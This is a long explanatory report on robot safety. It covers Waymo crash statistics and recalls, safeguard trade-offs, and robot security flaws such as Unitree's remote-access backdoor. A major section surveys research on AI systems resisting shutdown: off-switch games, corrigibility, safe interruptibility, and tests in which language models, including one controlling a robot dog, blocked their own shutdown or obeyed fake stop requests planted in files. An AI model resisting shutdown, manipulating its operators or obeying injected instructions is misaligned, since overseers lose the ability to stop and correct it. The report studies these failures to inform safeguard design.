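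Fast repairs don't always work. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company finished sending out a correction on 17 November 2025. A year later the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator found that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished sending out the correction. The fleet was growing, so the correction may still have helped, but it didn't end the problem. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

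Some repairs can't be made remotely. Alt and colleagues expect that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Keeping every robot permanently online would avoid these visits but sacrifice some security and privacy.

Software firms are used to releasing a product and learning from its failures. But a robot's first failures may cause permanent injuries, which a later update can't undo, so safeguards against severe injury have to work before the first accident.

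Kolhar shows how a common scoring method obscures this. Engineers score each possible failure out of ten for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. A catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10, the same as a mild one that is rare and hard to detect (1 × 1 × 10). Engineers can avoid this by using the risk graph, where they first consider whether an injury would be irreversible.

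A robot's capability has little to do with whether the harm it causes can be reversed. A weak arm can cause permanent harm by handing a toddler a knife, while a very strong one that drops a crate in an empty warehouse causes damage that can be repaired.

### Injuries at work

Workplace accident records, which might settle whether capable robots are more dangerous, are thin. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *On Robots Killing People*, report 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017, or about 1.6 a year, which they think is probably an underestimate. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019 in which robot-related work injured an operator, with between 27 and 49 each year.

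Of the Korean accidents, 355 happened in manufacturing, which used 89% of the country's industrial robots. By these figures, robots in manufacturing were involved in accidents about three times as often as robots elsewhere. This would fit the first premise if factory robots are stronger. But the rate may also be higher because people work closer to them or because factories report accidents more thoroughly.

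Neither set of figures shows how risk changes with capability, because neither relates accidents to the hours robots worked. They do show that robots can be deadly without being intelligent, since most industrial robots of those decades repeated fixed programs.

Perlo and colleagues address the question more directly, citing several reports that industrial injuries increased after AI-controlled robots arrived. But a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence. Robots can speed up the work of the people around them, and a worker who strains their back keeping pace counts as injured even if no robot touched them. The increase might also reflect a busier site.

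### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars provide much better data. They are heavy and fast, drive without anyone at the wheel, and run the same software as thousands of others. If capability alone made robots dangerous, the data on these cars should show it.

The main difficulty is that the two kinds of driver report different things. During the period studied, companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), dealt with this by reading the companies' crash reports one by one:

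1. They took the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They removed incidents off public roads, those with a human driving, and those that weren't really crashes. This left 736.
3. For each one, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which works against the driverless cars.
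4. They compared the remaining crashes of Waymo's driverless cars with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

The comparison covers only Waymo because no other company publishes the miles it drives. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
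| With injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Running into the car ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

Allowing for chance, the overall reduction is between 60% and 75%. The last line is less certain because its range just includes no difference.

The study has several limits. Judging what a person would report is subjective. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be injured. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo's cars drove on slower streets. The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes, its rate was 3% higher than human drivers'. IIHS's president described the cars as safer "on a limited scale", according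 to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Waymo's own figures cover more driving, 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The company has an interest in the result, but its method comes from published research, including the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and it releases the data. Its injury crash rates, 0.67 per million miles for Waymo cars and 3.77 for human drivers, are more than twice those of Teoh and colleagues, partly because Waymo counts less severe injuries and adds an estimate for crashes that people don't report. Teoh and colleagues found almost the same reduction, 81%, despite counting differently, which makes both results more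 believable.

Crashes with injuries fell by 96% at intersections, but by only 48% in rear-end crashes. A likely reason is that software can keep a car from hitting the one in front but has little influence on the driver behind. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car was the one struck in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

The data are still too limited to compare deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but the human rate would predict only 1.1 in 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of having none over that distance. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

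The IIHS figures also show that a growing fleet can have more crashes even as its crash rate falls. From 2023 to 2024, Waymo's driverless miles rose from 9 million to 40 million, and its crashes rose from 16 to 47. Its crash rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, though with so few crashes the fall could be chance.

Waymo's cars show that a fast, heavy robot working unsupervised can do its job with fewer injuries than people do. This is strong evidence against the idea that capable robots must be more dangerous. But the cars have strong safeguards, including remote help and a formal safety review of each software release, so their record doesn't show that capable robots can do without them. Being safer than the average human driver also doesn't establish that the remaining risk is tolerable, because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, as Teoh and colleagues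 note.

Both comparisons also leave out freeways. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and days later the company issued two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state said three cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the fault involving closed lanes had led to no reported collisions or injuries.

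*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet, though another report gives 3,871. The second recall concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars for driving past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). A faulty brake would normally affect one car, but every car with this software could make the same mistake at a closed ramp.

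### What stronger safeguards cost

A stronger safeguard often makes the robot stop more frequently, so designers have to decide how strong it needs to be. For example, suppose a sensor misses one person in 100 and causes one false stop a week. A designer can add more sensors of the same quality and choose how many must detect a person before the robot stops. If the sensors' errors are independent, the results are as follows.

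| Arrangement | People missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 a week |
| Two sensors, either can stop the robot | 1 in 10,000 | 2 a week |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 in 50 | Almost none |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 1 in 3,400 | Almost none |

Three sensors do well on both counts, but they add cost, wiring and a voting circuit that can fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that duplicated components may share software, a communication link, calibration or a power supply, so their errors may not be independent.

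Workers also switch off safeguards that get in their way. Suppose that, when switched on, a strict safeguard fails to protect one person in 1,000, and a milder one that nobody disables fails to protect one in 100. The strict one protects more people only if workers disable it less than about 0.9% of the time. If they disable it 2% of the time, it leaves about 2.1% of people unprotected, about twice as many as the milder one.

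In a comment under Schneier and Ottenheimer's essay, a reader who used to write software for industrial machines gives an example of this. An experienced colleague decided that the safety systems were slowing him down, and he destroyed his hand in a router, a powered cutting tool. The anecdote illustrates the motive, but a single case isn't evidence of how common this is.

A guard can add to the danger. The American operator killed in 1984 had 15 years' experience in die casting, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*. He climbed over a safety rail and was trapped between the robot and a steel safety bar. If nothing rigid had been behind him, the robot might have pushed him aside.

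Alt and colleagues cite further evidence that safeguards in an AI model can make it less useful. On the benchmark IS-Bench, requiring models to reason explicitly about safety made them safer but substantially worse at their tasks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats neither safety nor task performance as a substitute for the other. For example, a high average success rate can hide rare, severe failures.

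The greatest drawback of delaying a robot to add stronger safeguards may be the injuries it would have prevented in the meantime. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is right, keeping the cars off the streets until they were perfect would have meant hundreds more such crashes. This argument applies to robots that take over dangerous work. A humanoid that folds laundry prevents few injuries, so waiting another year for better safeguards would do little more than inconvenience its owners.

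### Risk depends on the use

A robot's software and workplace both affect how strong its safeguards must be. Suppose a humanoid in a warehouse makes one dangerous movement every 100 hours, and a person is within reach 1% of the time. Without safeguards, it would endanger somebody once every 10,000 hours. If the tolerable rate is once in 10 million hours, its safeguards must reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000.

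Now the manufacturer installs a better AI model that makes a tenth as many dangerous movements.

| | Dangerous movements | Person within reach | Required risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, warehouse | 1 per 100 hours | 1% of the time | 1,000 |
| New model, warehouse | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1% of the time | 100 |
| New model, nursery | 1 per 1,000 hours | Always | 10,000 |

After the same improvement, the robot needs safeguards only a tenth as strong if it stays in the warehouse, but ten times as strong if the owner moves it to a nursery. In practice the nursery would need even stronger safeguards, because people tolerate less risk to small children.

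The safeguards a robot needs depend on the risk of a given use, so a more capable robot does not always need stronger ones. Greater capability raises the risk when it exposes people to more force, introduces hazards that neither the designers nor the robot recognise, removes supervisors who were catching errors that develop slowly, or spreads one fault across a fleet. It lowers the risk when the robot does the same job with fewer mistakes.

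The claim is still a useful rule of thumb, because owners usually give a more capable robot more to do. A manufacturer that sells a robot for any household task also can't know which tasks its owners will choose, so it has to provide safeguards for the riskiest use it can reasonably foresee.

The alternative to stronger safeguards is to restrict how robots are used. California's order left the cars and their software unchanged but barred them from freeways, where the state considered them a hazard.

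## Robots that can foresee being switched off

In the accidents described so far, nothing in the robot worked against its safeguards. A worn relay can stick, or a vision system can mistake a kneeling man for a box, whether or not someone is about to press the stop button. But if a robot's controller looks for the plan most likely to complete its task, and can predict that someone is about to switch the robot off, it may choose a plan that keeps the robot running.

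Engineers can't estimate this risk from failure rates, just as they can't with a human attacker. Suppose a stop mechanism has a gap that random faults expose once in 10,000 emergencies. A planner that compares thousands of plans might find the gap every time, if the plans that use it score higher. When researchers write that such a robot "wants" to stay on, they mean only that its controller ranks those plans higher, which doesn't require feelings.

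### How shutdown becomes an obstacle

In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". Writing in *Science* in 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a machine that doesn't resist its operators but may act too fast for them to intervene in time. He argued that people had therefore better be sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want.

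*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro that even a robot completely indifferent to its own survival must avoid being switched off if that would prevent it from reaching its goal. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, makes the same point more briefly by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

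Suppose a robot can carry coffee along either of two corridors. In the short one it will meet its owner, who has a 10% chance of switching it off, and the long one is empty. A planner that scores routes only by the chance that the coffee arrives gives the short corridor 90% and the long one 100%. The robot therefore takes the long corridor and avoids its owner, although nobody programmed it to do so.

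Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a robot may have several goals, some of which, such as respecting people's preferences, can conflict with staying on. If the coffee robot loses more points for evading its owner than it gains from a sure delivery, it takes the short corridor. The argument therefore needs assumptions about which goals the robot has and how much each one counts.

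Some researchers have tried to avoid those assumptions by counting the sets of rewards a system could have learned. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that a trained system is equally likely to have learned any set that fits its training, and show that in some unfamiliar situations most of those sets favour staying on. Thorstad replies that what a model learns in training carries over to new cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises earlier theorems on related grounds, arguing that facts about most possible goals reveal little about how a particular system will behave.

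These replies are persuasive against the idea that nearly every capable robot will resist being switched off. But Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown when about to cause an existential catastrophe, and a humanoid robot in a kitchen can injure someone with much less resistance than a catastrophe would require.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the question into a small game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't certain what that is. It is considering an action and has three options:

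- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, which the researchers call deferring. The human then either allows the action or presses the off switch.

Suppose the action is worth +4 or −6 to the human, with even odds. Acting at once yields 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 on average. If the human always judges correctly, they allow the action when it is worth +4 and press the switch when it is worth −6, so deferring to them yields 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = +2. Deferring is the best option, so the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working.

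Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human never errs, a robot of this kind never gains by disabling the switch, and it expects to do strictly better by deferring when it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The human's decision gives it useful information, like a free test before an operation. If the human pressed the switch at random, the decision would carry no information, and deferring would never be better than the best other option.

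Now suppose the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth +4, and the human judges wrongly 20% of the time.

- Acting yields 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 6 = 3.5.
- Deferring yields 0.95 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 6 = 2.98.

The robot does better by its own calculation if it bypasses the human. Deferring prevents the bad action when the human rightly presses the switch, for an expected gain of 0.05 × 0.8 × 6 = 0.24. It also prevents the good action when the human wrongly presses the switch, for an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.76. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the fewer errors the human can make before bypassing them becomes the better choice.

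| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Best result without asking | Highest human error rate at which deferring still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (switching itself off) | 40% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 27% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 7% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 1.5% |

A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. If an action has an even chance of being good but the robot puts that chance at 95%, it acts and produces −1 on average, while deferring to the same fallible human would have produced +1.

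This suggests that foresight and skill could weaken a safeguard. A robot that gets better at predicting results has good reason to be more confident, and so less reason to defer. Designers can make it artificially unsure, but then it does less good for its owner. In the paper's simulations, this loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the game

In the game, the human at the switch is the robot's only source of information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. A household humanoid that watches and listens to a family all day has many other sources.

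Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why a robot might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. In either case, waiting for the human's answer loses the advantage it had in the example.

The robot may also be uncertain about how to reach its goal when the mistake is in the goal itself. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by showing displeasure. The system might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows more formally that systems that learn people's values may ignore a shutdown command when their model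 of those values is wrong.

Other work has made the game more realistic without removing these problems. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human makes mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't always enough, as the example of the robot that is 95% sure shows.

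The right degree of doubt may also be hard to build in practice. The game's robot calculates with an explicit probability that a designer could set. A humanoid that runs on a foundation model may have no such number, so its designers would have to produce the doubt through training.

### Corrigibility

A robot that defers to people only when it calculates that deferring is best may stop when that calculation changes. Soares and colleagues wanted more dependable deference. They call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and they list four requirements. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or switch it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve people's ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

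They tested the idea on a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and found it surprisingly hard to get the rewards right. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for finishing a job and 2 for shutting down when someone presses its button. If the chance of a press is 50%, the robot can expect 6 points if it leaves the button alone. Blocking the button would guarantee it 10, so it gains if blocking loses it fewer than 4 points. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 15, the robot gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

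*Utility indifference*, a technique devised by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts a robot's reward so that the robot expects the same total whether or not somebody presses its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent built on their version of the technique shuts down when the button is pressed and won't give up any reward just to make a press more or less likely. They also found two serious flaws.

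The first problem concerns machines that the agent controls. Suppose it writes the software for the heavy machinery on a building site. The agent gains nothing from a successful shutdown, so it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery obey the stop button. If someone pressed the button, the agent could switch off while its excavators kept digging.

The other flaw is that the agent can have a reason to shut itself down after bad luck. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. The agent values each plan by what happens when the shutdown button isn't pressed. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button always means heads, and the plan scores 10. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might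 do something destructive to make people press it.

Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that the problem was far from solved. *Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes giving a system absolute duties instead of a total to maximise, so that it doesn't have to be made indifferent to the shutdown button. But the system will be motivated to find loopholes in its duties, so designers have to specify them precisely and train the system to follow them reliably, and Asimov's laws show how hard that is.

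### Safe interruptibility

A robot can also learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, without understanding what a stop button is for. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce its average reward for outdoor work to at most 0.5 points, so it learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it fetched boxes. The same process could teach a robot to disable its stop button.

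Their remedy is to keep interruptions out of what the robot learns. This depends on the learning method:

- *Q-learning* rates each action by the best action that could follow it. If a person forces the robot to do something else next, the rating stays the same, so the method is already safe.
- *Sarsa* rates each action by what the robot actually did next, including what people forced it to do, so the interruptions distort its ratings. It becomes safe if the robot learns from the action it would have chosen by itself.

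Orseau and Armstrong prove that the first method, and the second with this change, eventually behave as though nobody will ever interrupt them again. They prove a slightly weaker result for an idealised learner in a very broad class of environments. This is a good answer to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent learner must come to resist interruption.

The proofs rely on conditions that a physical robot may not meet. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the robot must be able to get from any state to any other, and a robot that has fallen down a stairwell can't. It must also keep exploring, so the button can't take effect on every press from the start. Under one schedule the proof allows, a robot that has been in a situation 10,000 times still ignores 1 press in 100 there. That is too unreliable for an emergency stop, although a separate circuit could handle emergencies. The researchers also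 left open whether *policy search*, a family of methods engineers often use to train walking robots, can be made safe in this way.

Safe interruptibility prevents a robot from learning the wrong lesson from past interruptions, but it doesn't deal with a robot that runs on a foundation model and can work out what a red button does from its label before anyone has pressed it.

### Thornley's proposal

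In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers how to design a useful agent that shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button and tries neither to prevent nor to cause a press. Thornley proves that agents that meet some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press, even when they must sacrifice something to do so.

One of these conditions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad doubts that an agent that respects people's wishes would meet this condition. A dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it, but may still drop it when told to. A request to stop is also a warning that continuing could be harmful. The criticism is fair if training has made the robot care about such requests, which the designers need to establish.

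In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such a robot would rather fold ten shirts in an hour than five, but it has no preference between working for one hour and working for two. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the robot won't sacrifice anything to change when it is shut down. The proof doesn't cover resistance that requires no sacrifice, though in practice almost any resistance takes some time or effort. It also doesn't show that training can produce such an agent.

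Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to train both simple learning agents and language models not to influence their own shutdown. The simple agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to postpone their shutdown. They learned to choose almost at random how long they would run, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in that time. In the tests, training roughly halved the chance that an agent would influence its shutdown. This is progress, but a safety function requires a much larger reduction.

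Thorstad points out that this indifference can make an agent give up large rewards. In one example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, but the trained agent sometimes doesn't, no matter how many coins the extra steps would bring. A rescue robot trained this way might have no preference between searching a collapsed building for another hour and stopping.

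### What current models do

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour in simulation but didn't eliminate it. A Palisade post gives the remaining rate as 2 in 100.

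The physical test was small, so its result of three cases in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The meaning of the result is also disputed. The model had been ordered to patrol a room and saw a button that would end the patrol. Without the explicit instruction, it had to guess which took priority, so it may have misunderstood its orders rather than tried to preserve itself.

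This explanation comes from a debate about an earlier, software-only test by Palisade. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message included an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. Schlatter et al. (2026) report in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models resisted up to 97% of the time even with an explicit instruction.

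Researchers at Google DeepMind then argued that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation, as BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* recounts. According to Thorstad, the three models they tested completely stopped resisting when the researchers explained how to comply. The models also stopped when told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. If self-preservation had caused the behaviour, that explanation should have increased their resistance.

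This is good evidence against a survival instinct in those models, though nobody has shown that the same clarifications would work on the robot dog. But Omohundro's argument doesn't require such an instinct. A model that keeps going because its orders mention only the task is doing what the coffee robot does. If ambiguous orders are the cause, the problem looks easier to fix, because designers can write clearer ones. Still, 2 failures in 100 trials is a high rate for a stop button, because it would limit the risk reduction factor to 50, which is SIL 1 on the scale for rarely used functions.

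*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) removed some of the ambiguity by inserting plain stop requests into records of software agents at work and giving the agents a way to check that each request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the agents failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the type of work. Some refused even after confirming that the request was genuine, often because they put the task first or had nearly finished.

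The researchers also ran tests without the check, and others with a fake stop request hidden in a file the agent was reading. The table shows results for five of the models on one set of tasks.

| Model | Ignored a real request, with check | Ignored a real request, no check | Obeyed a fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
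| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a check on who was giving the order, the models that stopped most readily for their operators also tended to stop for anyone else. A robot that can't tell who is giving the order must likewise risk either stopping needlessly or ignoring an order it should obey. For an emergency stop, designers should accept needless stops, because a bystander has no time to prove their identity.

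Biyani and colleagues stress that they tested only whether agents obey a request they have already received. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would get a perfect score. For a robot with foresight, such manipulation may be a more important problem than disobedience.

### A stop out of reach, or a robot that doesn't resist

Designers can respond by putting the stop circuit where the robot's software can't reach it. If the button cuts the motors' power through its own wiring and safety controller, no command from the AI model can keep the power on, whatever the model's goals are. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* supports this design, because a shutdown button is meant for when every other assurance has failed. Engineers can also measure the circuit's failure rate without settling why the robot dog's model behaved as it did.

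But the circuit does nothing until somebody presses the button. A robot with foresight might stay away from people likely to press the button, stand in front of it, or give a reassuring answer when asked what it is doing. If such behaviour meant that people pressed the button in time in five out of ten emergencies instead of nine, the highest possible risk reduction factor would fall from 10 to 2, even with a perfect circuit.

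An independent circuit is also hard to build for a humanoid, because it needs its balance software running to stop without falling. Designers can prevent the AI model from altering that software, but the stop still depends on it. Cutting the robot's power doesn't turn off a stove it has lit or stop other machines it has started.

Soares and colleagues raise the deeper objection that it is unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a system smarter than people might find a way around limits that seemed solid. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, which nobody would do. The comparison is a good argument for fixing the robot's goals, but a weak one against a separate stop circuit, because a toaster's owner still wants to be able to unplug it.

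The other response is to train a corrigible robot, one that doesn't resist being switched off. This can also protect people before anyone presses the button, because such a robot wouldn't mislead its owner or block the way to the button. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training could plausibly make corrigibility stable.

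Corrigibility is hard to demonstrate in a real robot. The proofs concern idealised agents, so the evidence has to come from tests. To be 95% confident that a robot resists shutdown in fewer than 1 emergency in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 realistic trials in which it never resists. The trials would have to give it opportunities to prevent a shutdown request as well as to ignore one. Even then, a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Biyani and colleagues asked other AI models to judge how likely their transcripts were to be tests. The models rated transcripts based on standard benchmarks at about 95% or higher, and those based on real developers' conversations at 79%.

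Both responses are needed, because the circuit works even if training has failed, and good training provides protection until someone reaches the button. At present there is more reason to trust the circuit, because its failure rate is known and even the best training still leaves failures that a safety engineer would consider frequent.

A robot needs a safeguard against its own plans when it can predict a shutdown, has some means of preventing it, and has a goal that the shutdown would frustrate. A fenced arm that repeats a fixed program needs no such safeguard, however strong it is. If a robot that meets these conditions gains foresight, its stop must become harder to defeat, even if the robot is no heavier or faster. When a shutdown does not conflict with the robot's goal, foresight can make stopping safer. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that a robot whose owners switch it off every night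 at 2 a.m. should arrange its work so that the interruption does little harm. A care robot that expected to be switched off could put its patient down first.

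## Hijacked robots and disabled safeguards

An outsider can make even a corrigible robot dangerous by taking over its controls or switching off its safeguards. Most safety calculations treat failures as random, but an intruder chooses what fails and when.

In the earlier example of one million robots that test their protective stops every shift, 200 random failures a year led to fewer than one injury. Suppose instead that an intruder disables the stops and force limits in 200 robots and waits until somebody is standing in front of each one. The same number of failed stops could then injure 200 people.

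A single weakness can also expose every robot of a model. In *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his new DJI vacuum cleaner with a game controller. DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuum cleaners in 24 countries. He could have used their cameras and microphones, but he reported the flaw.

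### Why a PL or SIL doesn't cover attacks

A performance level or SIL depends largely on how often parts break. Duplicating a channel improves the rating because two independent channels rarely break together. But an intruder who can send commands to both channels can disable both at once, so the second adds little protection against intruders unless they can't reach it.

Self-testing has a similar weakness. If an intruder sends the same false "all clear" through both channels, the controller that compares them detects no fault.

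The risk of an attack can also change suddenly, whereas failure rates change slowly. When researchers publish a flaw, many more people can exploit that flaw even though the robot hasn't changed. Security specialists score flaws from 0 to 10 by severity, not by how often somebody will use them, so engineers can't convert the scores into failures per hour.

The ratings are still useful for circuits that intruders can't reach. If no outside network leads to an emergency stop's button, controller and contactors, nobody can disable it remotely. The stop in the Siemens humanoid cell is more exposed because it passes through the robot's own computer. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher who found flaws in a version of the same humanoid, warns that an intruder could turn off its collision detection and other safety checks (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). A safety filter running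 on that computer would protect people from the AI model's mistakes, but not from someone who controls the computer.

### Security flaws in robots on sale

The Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, came with a remote-access service that its manual didn't mention. Anyone with the right access key could watch through the robot's cameras and, if the owner had kept the factory password, control it. CyberInsider reports that 1,919 of the robots had connected to the service, some of them at American universities.

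Researchers first told Unitree of their suspicions in December 2023, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from AHA!, a group that coordinates the publication of security flaws. Unitree cancelled the key in March 2025, within two days of the researchers' full report. The notice still advised owners to remove the service, because a new key would expose the robots again. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree said that it had since shut the service down, that hackers had obtained the key illegally, and that its newer models were unaffected. One of the researchers could not say whether the company had meant to spy on customers or had just programmed carelessly.

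Six months later, the same researchers published a different flaw in four of those newer models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaw gave an intruder complete control of a robot, and that an attack could spread from one robot to the next by radio. The table compares these cases with three from 2026.

| Robots | Number exposed | Maker's response |
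|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 robot dog | 1,919 had connected | Cancelled the key, then shut down the service |
| Unitree Go2 and B2 robot dogs, G1 and H1 humanoids | No count | Announced in September 2025 that most fixes were complete |
| Unitree G1 EDU humanoid | No count; the researcher tested two | Fixed its cloud service in July 2026 and released new software in September |
| Shark vacuum cleaners | Up to about 674,000 in one region | Fixed its cloud service in July 2026 |
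| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 robot dog | No count | No fix reported |

Unitree's response improved. In 2025 it told the researchers that a fix might take years, and AHA! (2025) confirmed that October's updates had not fixed the vulnerability. In 2026 it fixed the main flaw in its cloud service within about two months of Laflamme's report. When Laflamme published his findings, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm which software version would fix the remaining flaws. Days later, Unitree released a version that does, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), though Laflamme hasn't checked it.

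These cases show what intruders could do, but they don't measure how often intrusions happen. Researchers found all of these flaws, and none of the reports describes an injury. The Shark figure counts vacuum cleaners that seemed to have the affected feature, and the researcher took control only of one that he owned. Unitree may appear so often because its robots are cheap enough for researchers to buy.

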